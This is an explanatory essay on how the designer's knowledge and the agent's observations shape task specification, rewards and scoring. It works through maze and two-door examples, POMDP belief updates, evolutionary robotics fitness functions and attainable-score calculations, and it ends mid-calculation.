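# How Task Specification and Evaluation Depend on What the Designer Knows and What the Learning Agent Can Observe

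## What the designer knows and what the agent observes

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and changes how it chooses them based on the results. The designer who sets its task usually knows more about the task than the agent can learn. In a maze, for example, the designer drew the layout and has the map. The agent's sensors detect only which of the four sides of its current square have walls.

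In a maze of seven squares, the only way from the start leads north to a junction. This lower junction has a dead end to its east and a corner to its west. The corner leads north to an upper junction, which has the exit one step to its east and another dead end one step to its west. Both junctions have a wall to the north and openings on the other three sides, so the agent's sensors give the same reading at both. The shortest way out takes four steps: north, west, north, east.

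A *task* is a goal in an environment and the conditions under which the agent must reach it, such as getting out of a maze using only wall sensors. The *designer* is whoever sets the task, the training signal or the score. The *state* is everything about the environment at a given moment that affects what happens next or the score. In a fixed maze, it is the square the agent is on. An *observation* is the information about the state that reaches the agent. The agent's *history* is all the instructions, observations, actions and rewards it has received or produced so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, from the information it has. A *reward* is a number assigned to what the agent does, and the agent is trained to maximise reward over time. The *scorer* is the procedure that turns behaviour into a number or a verdict, such as a reward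 function or a set of tests that the designer runs on the finished work. The *information gap* is what the designer knows about the task that the agent cannot tell from its history.

Suppose the agent loses one point for every step it takes until it is out. An agent without memory has to follow the same rule at both junctions. If it always turns west, it gets past the lower junction, runs into the dead end at the upper one, comes back, turns west again and never leaves. If it always turns east, it never gets beyond the lower junction. Tossing a coin between west and east gets it out in eight steps on average. An agent that has learned this maze and remembers whether it has passed the corner needs four steps.

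*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the same trouble in a robot that drives around an office building, where a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. Without memory, the robot must treat places that look alike the same way. If it follows fixed rules, it tends to get stuck in loops. Adding some randomness to its choices helps somewhat, but to act really well it needs to remember what it has done and observed.

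### The partially observable Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe such situations with a model from operations research, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has six parts.

| Part, in plain words | Symbol | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| The states the environment can be in | S | The seven squares |
| The actions open to the agent | A | A step north, east, south or west |
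| The chance of each next state, given the present state and the action | T(s, a, s′) | 1 for the neighbouring square if no wall is in the way; less if the wheels slip |
| The expected reward for an action in a state | R(s, a) | −1 for each step until the agent is out |
| The observations the agent can receive | Ω | The possible patterns of walls |
| The chance of each observation, given the action and the state it led to | O(s′, a, o) | 1 for the true pattern; less if a sensor is faulty |

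S, A, T and R alone define an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always observes the state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. When Ω and O are added, the agent receives an observation o instead of the state s. In both cases, the agent aims to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

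The same model also works for agents built on language models. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) defines a task as a POMDP plus an initial state and a goal specification, which is an instruction or question in ordinary language. This version leaves out R because the goal specification defines what counts as done. Hartmann and Koller find that realistic tasks are rarely fully observable, though chess and small artificial worlds such as a 9-by-9 grid are.

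Since the agent never receives s, its policy has to work from the history. The complete history would serve as a state in its own right, but it keeps growing, which makes it unusable in practice, as *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes in restating the model. So the agent needs a summary. The classic one is the *belief state*, b, which assigns a probability to each state the agent might be in. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

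b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The agent works out where the action may have led, weights each place by how well it fits the observation, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, numbered from the west, with the goal on the third. The other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and an agent that runs into an end wall stays put. The agent starts on square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, moves east, and does not observe the goal. The move alone gives square 2 a probability of 0.30 (the agent came from square 1), square 4 also 0.30 (it was already there and hit the wall), and square 1 0.067 (the move went the wrong way). The remaining third is on the goal square, which the observation rules out, so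 rescaling gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east without observing the goal, the probability of square 4 is 0.736. An agent that kept only its best guess about the current square would lose the uncertainty that should make a lost robot look for a landmark. The full belief state keeps that uncertainty, and Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nothing else in the history would then help the agent earn more reward.

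The update uses T and O, which amount to the map and the sensor specification. Kaelbling and colleagues are solving a planning problem and assume a complete and correct model. A designer may have such a model, but an agent that has to learn its environment does not.

In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) start from the agent's side instead. They describe the environment by the probability ρ(o | h, a) of the next observation o given the history h and the action a, with no explicit state. The agent keeps a bounded summary called the *agent state*, which it updates at each step from the previous summary, the action and the new observation. Its actions depend on the history only through this summary. The summary includes information about the present situation, such as whether the agent has passed the corner, and about the environment, such as which side the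 exit was on last time. In an arcade game, the agent might keep only the last few video frames, and Lu and colleagues warn that such a restriction can make some levels of performance unattainable.

The two accounts also define reward differently, which matters for scoring. Kaelbling and colleagues let R depend on the hidden state, so a reward can depend on facts the agent never observes. Lu and colleagues make reward a function of the history, the action and the next observation, all of which are available to the agent.

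The designer does not know everything either. Lu and colleagues distinguish randomness that remains even when the environment is fully known, such as the next shape to fall in Tetris, from ignorance of the environment itself. They point out that designers can be ignorant in this way too, since someone who builds an agent for arcade games may not know which game it will play. In the maze, a map removes ignorance of the layout, but nobody can use it to predict when a wheel will slip.

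### Where the designer's knowledge enters

Suppose the designer now redraws the maze before every run, tossing a coin at each junction to decide whether the correct path goes west or east. Anyone with the map still gets out in four steps. An agent without it has to guess twice, and each wrong guess adds two steps, so it averages six steps if it remembers which dead ends it has tried. The map can be used at four points in this setup.

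The designer can pass knowledge to the agent most directly through its observations and instructions. The designer can display the map, paint arrows on the floor or write "west, then east" in the instructions, and the agent can use any of these while it acts. A language model gets its observations, tools and memory through the *harness*, the software around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* holds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and model together.

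The designer's knowledge can also reach the agent through the training signal. The designer can use the map to compute the distance from each square to the exit, then reward every step that shortens it. The agent receives rewards based on the map but not the map itself, and only for as long as someone provides them. Some test environments continue to provide them. ScienceWorld, a text world of simulated science experiments, reports the fraction of hand-written sub-goals that the agent has completed, and Hartmann and Koller class such intermediate rewards as part of the observation. The agent then receives some of the designer's knowledge of the steps to the goal during the task as well as in training.

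A teacher can also provide examples or demonstrations. A person with the map, for instance, can walk the maze and let the agent copy. Researchers call a teacher *privileged* if it uses information that the agent will lack later. Over many redrawn mazes, this teacher turns west half the time and east half the time at the same pattern of walls. The map shows a good reason for each turn, but the turns look random in the agent's data, which doesn't include the map.

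Finally, the designer can use the map in scoring. For example, the designer might pass only runs that take exactly four steps, the length of the shortest route. An agent without the map must guess right at both junctions to pass, which happens in one run out of four. Its *attainable score*, the highest expected score that any policy using only the agent's information can reach, is therefore 25 per cent. The agent still gets out of every maze, so this score should not be read as the share of mazes it can solve.

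Knowledge the designer uses to train or evaluate an agent need not be available to the agent when it acts. An agent trained on the original maze with distance rewards will learn to go west and then east, but that route is no better than a guess when the agent is tested on redrawn mazes without rewards. The designer uses the map to train and score the agent, while the agent must choose its moves using only its four wall sensors and the route it has learned.

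It is still normal to score an agent from outside. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, say that outside observers should set and apply the performance measure, and that an agent can often do well without explicit knowledge of it. For example, a square-root program can be accurate without containing a description of accuracy. Problems arise when the scorer checks for something the agent needed to know but wasn't told. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without naming a file path, while the hidden tests look for the script at a specific path.

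Designers can also write knowledge into the program before it runs. Russell and Norvig imagine a clock whose maker foresaw its owner's trip to Australia and built it to reset itself to local time on the right day. The clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its maker. Built-in knowledge closes the information gap only while the designer's assumptions hold.

### Three shortages that look alike

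An agent can fail because it never receives the information it needs, has not learned to use information it does receive, or did not seek out information it could have obtained. A designer cannot tell from a low score alone which of these happened, and the remedies have little in common.

An agent cannot learn from information it never receives. Suppose the designer privately deducts ten points after each run in which the agent crosses a certain floor tile. If the tile moves before each run and the agent's sensors register only walls, no training will help the agent avoid it. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses an empty Paris street to greet a friend and is flattened by a cargo door from a passing airliner. He acted rationally, because rationality concerns expected success given what one has perceived. They argue that one cannot blame an agent for missing what it could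 not perceive and that, fairness aside, nobody can build an agent to a specification that demands whatever action turns out best.

In the original maze, by contrast, the agent does observe the corner's pattern of walls. If it still turns west at both junctions, it has either dropped the observation from its summary or never learned what it means. Language-model agents have the same problem with web pages. Hartmann and Koller report that HTML pages have proved particularly hard for such agents to process, even though the relevant item is somewhere in the code. More training, more memory, or a screenshot in place of the code may help in these cases.

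Information that the agent could obtain is the case designers most easily confuse with the others. In a POMDP, the agent can gather information through ordinary actions, such as asking for directions, reading a map or searching for a landmark. These take time or energy but lead to better choices later. In Russell and Norvig's example, a pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking acts irrationally even though he never perceived the truck, because a rational agent would have looked first. One task in Hartmann and Koller's survey is a request for a playlist with enough songs to last through the day's workout. The agent has to look up the length of the workout because the instruction doesn't include it. For coding agents, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends checking whether the agent asks a clarifying question instead of guessing when the request is underspecified.

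To tell these cases apart in the model, we can compare the agent's histories in two situations that call for different actions. If the histories already differ and the agent acts the same in both, it is failing to use information it has. If they are the same but would have differed if the agent had acted differently, it failed to look or ask. If nothing the agent could do would make them differ, the information is out of its reach. Which case applies depends on the actions the designer allows. Hartmann and Koller restrict their survey to tasks in which the user states a goal at the outset and then takes no further part. An agent given an ambiguous instruction in such a task cannot ask anyone what it means, so if the environment does not settle the matter either, the agent cannot get the information, even though one sentence from the user would have provided it.

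Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the problem. Conceptual analysis can establish whose description of a task an argument relies on, but it does not measure the size of any effect. A proof can set an upper limit on any agent's performance in environments that meet its assumptions. Controlled experiments can measure the effect of adding or removing one piece of information, but only in the environments tested. Audits of benchmarks, the standard collections of test tasks, can count how often scoring requires something the agent was never given. Studies of designers at work can show how such faults arise, by recording what people do when they write tasks and rewards and where they go wrong.

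## Conceptual analyses: whose description of the task is used

"The agent turned west at the lower junction" describes the agent's behavior in the designer's terms. The designer knows from the map which junction is lower, but the agent's sensors give the same reading at both. Such terms are fine in a report of what happened, but they cause problems when the designer writes them into the agent's program, reward or score and assumes that the agent can make the same distinctions.

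### Four places to look for an agent's knowledge

Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, asks whether a robot's representations belong to the robot, its designer or an observer, and where the robot's knowledge is. By "robot" he means any model of thinking that runs as a computer program. Since the mid-1970s, most researchers had agreed that such a program should hold knowledge about the world and reason from it to plans and actions. Clancey compares that view with three newer ones, each of which places the knowledge somewhere else.

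In classical planning, the designer stores knowledge in the robot's memory as a map, some constraints and perhaps scripts of typical activities, which the program reads as instructions. Many of these entries are regularities that an outside observer would notice, such as "at the lower junction, go west" in the maze.

Stanley Rosenschein puts the knowledge in the designer's specification of the robot. He formally describes how the machine's state should correspond to the environment's state, then compiles that description into a digital circuit. A circuit for the maze might have one wire that is on exactly when the agent has passed the corner. The designer knows what the wire means, but the robot contains no statement about corners, and the wire only affects its next move.

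Philip Agre describes knowledge as the ability to maintain a relationship with nearby things. The world of his program contains ice cubes, which are useful for destroying bees, and one of the program's terms is "the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with". This term refers to whichever ice cube currently has that role, given where the program is and what it is doing. The program therefore needs no map with numbered ice cubes and can rely mostly on local information.

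Harold Cohen's program AARON draws people standing in gardens. Cohen, an artist, was concerned that any description of the drawings he built in would fix the range of what AARON could draw. So he gave it only sparse descriptions of objects and simple rules for a flat surface, such as finding enough space for the next figure. Each line depends on what AARON has already drawn. Viewers see a scene with depth, and Clancey concludes that it is the viewers who attribute knowledge of three-dimensional space to the program.

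These approaches still depend on the designer. Clancey grants that Agre's hyphenated names may be ordinary program variables with more revealing labels. Rosenschein's circuit still reflects the conditions Rosenschein chose to distinguish, and compiling it only makes it faster. Clancey asks how far the designer's commitments can be removed from the machine, and suggests restricting the built-in terms to the sensations that the agent's sensors supply.

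He also makes a stronger claim, that nobody can fix the meaning of a specification objectively, because it depends on how the designer interprets it. A designer does not need to accept this claim to set a task, and can still drive the robot through the maze and check whether the wire is on in the right squares. The useful part of the argument is that the designer needs to check this, because a variable's name is no evidence that the agent's observations support it.

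### What an observer sees and what the sensors register

Pfeifer and Scheier, in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, turn these distinctions into advice for building robots. Their frame-of-reference problem concerns the relationships among the designer, the observer, the agent and the environment, plus the animal if the robot models one. The designer is often also the observer, which makes the two roles easy to confuse. Pfeifer and Scheier hold that behaviour cannot be reduced to a mechanism inside the agent, because it arises from the agent's interaction with its environment.

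In their account, "task" is itself an observer's term. A designer who tells a robot to mow a lawn wants short grass, but specifies the method instead of the goal because they can't think of another way to get it. Animals have no tasks in this sense. An observer sees that food ends up in the nest and summarises the animal's behaviour as "collecting food", but the animal need not represent that task internally.

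The same goes for dividing behaviour into parts. Suppose a friend gets up in a cafeteria and leaves for a class. An observer might describe this as "avoiding a chair" and "going toward the exit", or as "moving left leg forward" and "moving right leg forward". Pfeifer and Scheier call the choice of parts largely arbitrary and warn against assuming that the friend has an internal module for each one.

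They also describe a gap in what the designer knows about the agent. How far one agent can control another depends on what it knows of the other's internal state, and a learning agent acquires a history that its designer only partly knows. A designer with a perfect map of the maze may therefore still be unable to predict what a trained agent will do in it.

Nolfi (1996), in *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, tested whether an observer's divisions of behaviour are useful inside a controller. Following Sharkey and Heemskerk, he distinguishes a *distal* description of behaviour, which uses the observer's terms, such as "approach" and "avoid", from a *proximal* description, which gives the agent's motor response to each sensor state. The distal description depends on the environment and the robot's body as well as the controller, so a simple controller can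 produce behaviour that looks complicated from outside.

His robot was a Khepera, a wheeled machine 55 mm across, fitted with a gripper. It had to clear five cylinders from a walled arena by picking them up and dropping them over the wall. A small neural network controlled it. The network's seven inputs were six infrared readings of nearby objects in front and a signal that showed whether the gripper held something. Its four outputs set the speeds of the two wheels and triggered ready-made routines for picking up and releasing.

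Nolfi evolved the connection strengths in simulation over 1,000 generations of 100 controllers each. In each generation, the 20 controllers with the highest scores each produced five copies with small random changes. He repeated this ten times for each of five network designs. In one design, Nolfi himself divided the work between a module for an empty gripper and a module for a full one. In another, which he calls emergent modular, each output had two competing modules, and evolution determined which of them took control in which circumstances. The other three designs had no modules.

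In simulation, all but the simplest design did well by the end. The designs differed more on the real robot, where seven of the ten emergent modular controllers cleared the arena without a mistake such as hitting a wall or trying to grasp one. Only one or two of the ten controllers for each of the other designs did.

The evolved modules did not match the parts an observer would name. One of the most successful controllers used both of its right-wheel modules whether it was searching, approaching a cylinder, avoiding one or carrying one. Which module had control depended mostly on whether something was within about 30 mm and within about 100 degrees of straight ahead.

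Nolfi explains this by the limits of the robot's sensors. "Approach a cylinder" and "avoid a wall" are probably easy to learn separately, but choosing between them requires telling cylinders from walls, which this robot can do only from a few positions. A controller divided along those lines needs a selection mechanism with information that the robot often lacks. Nolfi's own hand-made division avoided this problem because the gripper signal was one of the inputs, but evolution had to produce the same responses twice for every situation in which it made no difference whether the gripper was full or empty.

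Nolfi observed the mismatch between modules and named behaviours directly, and it also appeared in other evolved controllers. His comparison of designs is weaker evidence, because the emergent modular network took 1,024 bits to encode and the hand-divided one took 480, and he did not test a hand-divided network of equal size. Extra capacity may account for part of the advantage. He adds that his conclusion may hold only, or especially, for neural networks that must produce sharp changes in behaviour from similar inputs.

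Nolfi's distal knowledge, his observer's view of the task, was a poor basis for wiring the network but was still useful in training. The score counted cylinders dropped outside the arena, although none of the seven inputs recorded where a dropped cylinder landed. His view as an observer also helped him notice that robots carrying a cylinder seldom met another one during training, so they did not learn to avoid it. Placing a new cylinder in front of the robot each time it picked one up helped much more than penalizing it for failing to avoid the second cylinder.

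### Three ways to classify a score

In artificial evolution, the scorer is called a *fitness function*, and it determines which controllers get copied. Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, classify fitness functions on three scales, which they collectively call Fitness Space.

The functional–behavioural scale separates the causes of behaviour from its effects. For a walking robot, a functional score might measure the frequency and size of the oscillations that drive the legs, and a behavioural score the distance covered. To use a functional score, the designer must already know which oscillations produce walking. A functional score also misses faults outside the controller. If a wheeled robot starts to veer because a wheel has worn down, its internal signals may still be perfect. With a behavioural score, evolution can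 compensate for the worn part, but it may also produce a robot that crawls instead of walking.

The explicit–implicit scale concerns how many constraints a person imposes on selection. The number of terms in the function is a rough indicator.

The external–internal scale concerns whether the robot can measure the variables in the score. A variable is external if the robot cannot measure it directly, such as the exact distance to an obstacle, which requires a positioning device or an outside observer. Internal variables are those the robot can measure itself, such as its energy level and the state of its sensors. In a simulation the difference is only formal, because the programmer can read every variable. On a physical robot, measuring an external variable may require a camera with tracking software.

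Floreano and Urzelai illustrate the scales with two imaginary fitness functions for a walking robot:

f₁ = 2a + b·d

f₂ = c + d

Here a is the leg controller's oscillation frequency, which is functional and internal and is rewarded for matching a pattern the designer chose in advance. The distance covered, b, is behavioural and external. The state of the motors, c, and the state of a bump sensor under the belly, d, are both behavioural and internal.

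Some invented numbers show how the functions rank different robots. Let a, c and d range from 0 to 1, with d = 1 when the belly stays off the floor, and let b be the distance in metres.

| What the robot does | a | b | c | d | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks 3 m in the expected rhythm | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Walks 3 m in a different rhythm | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Steps on the spot in the expected rhythm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
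| Drags itself 3 m on its belly in a different rhythm | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With f₂, stepping on the spot earns as much as walking, and Floreano and Urzelai expect it might produce robots that dance without getting far. With f₁, walking scores higher, but a robot that covers the same ground in an unexpected rhythm loses two points. They expect f₁ to produce efficient gaits but to require extra measuring equipment and probably more generations and a larger population.

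The two functions differ on all three scales at once, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of external measurement. The penalty for an unexpected rhythm comes from the variable a, which the robot can measure. The external variable b separates walking from dancing. A designer could use b·d alone, which would be external and behavioural and would impose no rhythm.

### How much of the solution the score contains

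Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, classify fitness functions by how much the designer must already know about the solution. They call a term "behavioural" if it measures how the robot acts and "aggregate" if it measures what the robot has accomplished. Floreano and Urzelai use "behavioural" differently, applying it to the distance a walking robot covers, which is closer to an aggregate term in this scheme.

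| Type of fitness function | What the designer supplies | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The correct output for each input | Very high |
| Behavioural | The ways the robot should act | High |
| Functional incremental | A sequence of simpler abilities to learn first | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of ways to act and results to achieve | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | A sequence of harder environments | Moderate |
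| Competitive | A contest with other robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Only what counts as success | Very low |

A behavioural term can teach something other than what its designer has in mind. A designer who wants a robot to avoid obstacles might reward it for turning when its front sensors detect something close. Nelson and colleagues point out that the robot then learns to turn when those sensors respond, and that avoiding objects is only the effect the designer expects this to have.

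Measures of partial success also contain assumptions. For a robot that has to reach a light, a score based on straight-line distance assumes that closer is better, which can be wrong in a building with walls and corridors. In the seven-square maze, for example, the exit is one square from the lower junction, directly behind its north wall. The correct step, west, increases the straight-line distance to about 1.4 squares, so a reward for straight-line progress would penalise it. A reward based on distance along the corridors would favour that step, but computing this distance takes more of the map.

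Leaving out all such knowledge can prevent selection from working. If a robot must carry objects to a nest and the score counts only objects delivered, every randomly wired controller is likely to score zero, so selection has no basis for choosing among them. This is called the bootstrap problem. Nelson and colleagues suggest using a tailored score until some robots succeed at least occasionally, then switching to a pure success-or-failure score combined with competition among the robots. They found that most work in the field used behavioural or tailored functions, which designers arrived at by trial and error.

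This ranking is independent of the external–internal scale. The count of objects in the nest includes almost no knowledge of how to collect them, but the robot may be unable to measure it. A reward for turning when the front sensors respond is entirely internal and specifies much of the solution.

### A sensor that the controller does not receive

Floreano and Urzelai also ran an experiment in which a real Khepera robot had to switch on a light. The lamp was at one end of a rectangular arena, above a grey patch of floor. At the other end, a black patch of floor, marked by a black stripe on the wall, acted as the switch. Each controller ran for 500 cycles of a tenth of a second, starting from a random position with the light off. Its fitness was the number of cycles the robot spent on the grey patch with the light on, divided by 500.

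A sensor under the robot detected whether the floor was white, grey or black. A computer used this reading to switch on the lamp and calculate the fitness, but the controller never received the reading. The controller's inputs were four readings of nearby objects, three of ambient light and three from a camera that distinguished shades of grey on the walls.

This fitness is internal by their definition because the robot's own sensors supply everything needed to calculate it, but the policy has no access to the colour of the floor. A designer who has checked that the robot can measure something therefore still has to check that it is available to the policy.

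The controllers still solved the task because the inputs they had were good substitutes. The stripe showed where the switch was, and the lamp lit up the goal. When Floreano and Urzelai disabled the camera input, performance dropped badly, which suggests that the robots were not finding the switch by random search. If the black patch had moved around with no mark on the wall, the floor sensor could have been used to score the runs just as well, but the controller would have had to search for the patch.

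The best evolved controllers reached a fitness of about 0.6 when the genetic encoding specified rules for changing connections while the robot moved, and about 0.5 when it specified fixed connection strengths. Both groups had the same inputs and the same scorer, so these figures compare genetic encodings, not internal and external scoring. Driving to the switch and back to the lamp uses up cycles, so even a controller with perfect information would score below 1, and a fitness of 0.6 does not mean that the robot failed in 40 per cent of its attempts.

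A later part of the study makes the classification look less important for the agent. Floreano and Urzelai transferred their best controllers to a larger robot, the Koala, and tracked its position with laser beams. They used that position to operate the lamp and compute the fitness. This is external scoring by their own definition, since it depends on outside equipment. But as before, the controller received readings from proximity, light and vision sensors and no direct information about whether the robot was in the scoring area.

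### Separate environments for the designer and the agent

*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) outlines a notation in which differences of this kind would be part of the task's description. A *world* is W = ⟨V, F, S₀, D, R⟩. V contains the variables, which are all the things that can change or hold a value. F contains the functions that turn each state into the next and act as the world's laws of nature. S₀ is the initial state, D gives the values each variable can take, and R contains relations that hold in every state.

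An *environment* is a view of this world, in the simplest case a selection of its variables with the values and laws that concern them. One world can have many environments for different agents and tasks, and a designer can compare where they overlap. The agent has a controller and a body, which consists of a list of the variables the controller can read and a list of those it can write. The floor sensor in the light-switching experiment would not be on the list of readable variables, even though it is attached to the robot.

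In this theory, a task is a problem assigned to an agent, together with the way the agent finds out about the problem. The agent may get a full description in advance, some hints, or only rewards as it reaches certain states. Two agents with the same goal but different instructions therefore have different tasks.

Thórisson and colleagues give the example of a car with a mass of 2 on a frictionless surface. The car starts at position 2 with 10 units of energy and must get beyond position 10 in less than 5 seconds with some energy left. The controller sets the power, from 0 to 10, and reads only the position, so it does not observe time or energy, which determine two of the three conditions for success.

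At full power the car arrives after 2.863 seconds, but the energy runs out after one second and the car coasts the rest of the way, so it fails the energy condition. At a power of 0.15 it arrives too late, after 9.865 seconds, with 8.52 units of energy left. By the same equations, a constant power of 2 would succeed in about 4.2 seconds with about 1.7 units left. An agent that knows the equations and starting values can work this out without reading the clock or the energy level. It can count its steps and add up the power it has used, because its history includes its own actions.

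Now suppose the designer changes the starting energy before each run and does not tell the agent. The agent can first detect a low supply when the car stops gaining speed, but by then the energy is gone and the run has failed. The goal, the laws and the scorer are unchanged, but whether the agent can reliably meet the energy condition now depends on a number that only the designer knows.

In *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, Belenchia (2021) develops this theory with diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. A physical quantity and the agent's reading of it are separate variables. In the cart-pole task, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, the goal concerns the pole's real angle θ, but the agent receives a measurement θ′. Other factors can affect θ′ without affecting θ, so a sensor can give poor readings for part of a run, or give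 no readings at all. Sensors also limit the detail that reaches the agent. In one diagram, seven physical variables reach the controller as two observations.

Belenchia assumes that the designer's view is complete, and treats the variables, mechanisms and goals the designer defines as facts about the world. The agent knows only what it has observed, and further experience can prove any of that knowledge wrong. The designer must therefore ensure that the definition fits the actual world. Clancey would object that a definition is only someone's interpretation. Belenchia's assumption is harmless for a maze that the designer drew. But the designer, like the agent, has only partial information about an office building or a customer's wishes, and mistakes in the definition then cause errors in the score.

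*The Pedagogical Pentagon* (Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink, 2017) names five parts of any theory of teaching machines: learners, task-environments, testing, training and teaching. The teacher's and learner's environments usually differ but overlap. The teacher's environment always includes the learner in some form, but the learner's may not include the teacher, who can change the learner's surroundings unseen or appear in them as a demonstrator or coach. The designer of an AI system counts as a teacher in this sense.

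The overlap determines which teaching methods can work. If a chess teacher does not know that a pupil is deaf, the teacher will probably start with spoken explanations, which never enter the pupil's environment, and change methods only after these fail. Bieger and colleagues therefore treat testing as part of teaching, because the teacher can use it to find out what the learner can do and has understood. For teaching by demonstration, they suggest considering how similar the teacher's body is to the learner's.

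They offer three explanations for a poor test result: the learner lacks the skill or knowledge, misunderstood the instruction, or did not care to do well. Their framework also allows for a fourth, that the test depends on a variable in the teacher's environment that is absent from the learner's.

### External or internal scoring

Floreano and Urzelai acknowledge that external scores are popular because they allow a detailed and precise assessment and are easier to design, since they fit the way an observer thinks about the behaviour. The invented robots above show why this precision is useful, because a score that leaves out the distance covered cannot distinguish walking from stepping on the spot.

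They favour internal scores partly for practical reasons. A score that needs a positioning system is hard to use outside the laboratory, and a designer who starts in simulation may have to abandon that score when evolution continues on a physical robot. They also argue that an external score may require behaviour that is too difficult for the robot's sensors, motors or controller. Restricting the score to what the robot can measure forces the engineer to rely less on an outside view that may be inaccurate.

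The practical argument is sound for anyone who has to keep training a robot where it works. The argument about observers proves less than it seems to, because a person also chose the terms of f₂, assuming that active motors and a belly off the floor amount to walking. That assumption is wrong for a robot that dances, even though the robot can measure both terms. Russell and Norvig's advice that outside observers should set the performance measure is compatible with either kind of score, since it concerns who decides what counts as success, not which instrument measures it.

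Evolution selects controllers only by their scores, so the instrument used to measure performance can't matter by itself. If an overhead camera and the floor sensor count the same cycles on the grey patch, the same controllers get copied, even though the camera is external. The choice of instrument matters when it leads the designer to reward something different, or when one instrument is noisier. To find out what the policy has to work with, a designer can check which variables in the score the policy receives or can infer, and which it would need in order to choose well.

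How much a particular mismatch reduces performance has to be measured. To compare external with internal scoring, one would evolve controllers with the same inputs, encoding and number of trials, and change only the variables in the score. One would then have to judge both groups by the same independent measure of success, rather than each by the score it evolved under. Floreano and Urzelai did not run that comparison. Existing papers cannot easily replace it, because according to Nelson and colleagues, most attempts that failed to produce a working controller have probably never been published.

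## Mathematical results on what an agent can use

A prize is behind either the left or the right door, with equal probability. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 1, opening the wrong one gives −1, and either ends the run. The agent can look first, which gives a reward of −0.1 and shows it where the prize is. The designer placed the prize and knows where it is from the start.

Before the agent looks, its history is the same wherever the prize is. Its policy works from the history, so it must give "open left" the same probability in both cases. This holds for any two situations x and y in any task:

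if h(x) = h(y), then π(a | h(x)) = π(a | h(y)) for every action a.

Here h(x) is the agent's history in situation x, and π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after history h. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same constraint with a function f that maps the full state to what the agent observes. If f gives the same result for two states, the policy must give each action the same probability in both.

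Training can change these probabilities but cannot make them differ between x and y. Tossing a coin does not help, because it comes up heads equally often whichever door hides the prize. The agent has to make the two histories differ, here by looking.

The constraint matters only for facts that vary between runs. If the designer always put the prize on the left, the agent could learn to open the left door without looking.

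### The attainable score

To find the best score the agent can reach, start with a single decision. The agent cannot choose a different action for each state, so what counts is the reward of an action averaged over the states that the history leaves possible:

R(h, a) = Σₛ Pr(s | h) R(s, a).

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, describe this as the reward function from the agent's perspective. At the start of the two-door task, opening either door has an average reward of ½ · 1 + ½ · (−1) = 0.

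An agent that must act immediately can get an expected reward of at most maxₐ Σₛ Pr(s | h) R(s, a), which is 0 here. Someone who knows the state can get an expected reward of Σₛ Pr(s | h) maxₐ R(s, a), which is 1. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because picking the best action for each state is at least as good as picking one action for all of them.

When the agent can act several times, an action can also bring in an observation that improves later choices. The best value after history h is then

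V\*(h) = maxₐ [ R(h, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | h, a) V\*(h, a, o) ],

where (h, a, o) is the history extended by the action and the new observation. The attainable score is V\* at the start of the run, and it can be worked out backwards from the end. With γ = 1, an agent that has looked opens the correct door and earns 1. Looking first is therefore worth −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, and opening a door straight away is worth 0, so the attainable score is 0.9.

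| Who acts | First move | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher who knows where the prize is | Opens the correct door | 1 |
| An agent that copies this teacher | Opens a door at random | 0 |
| The best policy for the agent | Looks | 0.9 |

The calculation takes the probabilities Pr(s | h) as input. In the two-door example, they follow from how the designer places the prize. In a real environment, the designer may be unsure of them. Lu and colleagues then treat the environment itself as a random quantity, with probabilities that express the designer's uncertainty. The accuracy of the resulting attainable score depends on the accuracy of those probabilities.

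### When a look can be wrong

Now suppose each look indicates the correct side with probability 0.8, independently of earlier looks, and still carries a penalty of 0.1. Each reading multiplies the odds in favour of the side it indicates by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Readings for opposite sides cancel, so the odds depend only on how many more readings one side has than the other. A lead of one gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. A lead of two gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17, which is about 0.94.

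Consider an agent that looks until one side leads by two and then opens that door. Its score is easiest to compute by taking the looks in pairs:

1. Both looks in a pair name the correct side with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the wrong side with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Otherwise they cancel and the agent is back where it started.
2. A pair therefore ends the search with probability 0.68. The agent needs 1 / 0.68 = 1.47 pairs on average, or 2.94 looks, which cost 0.294.
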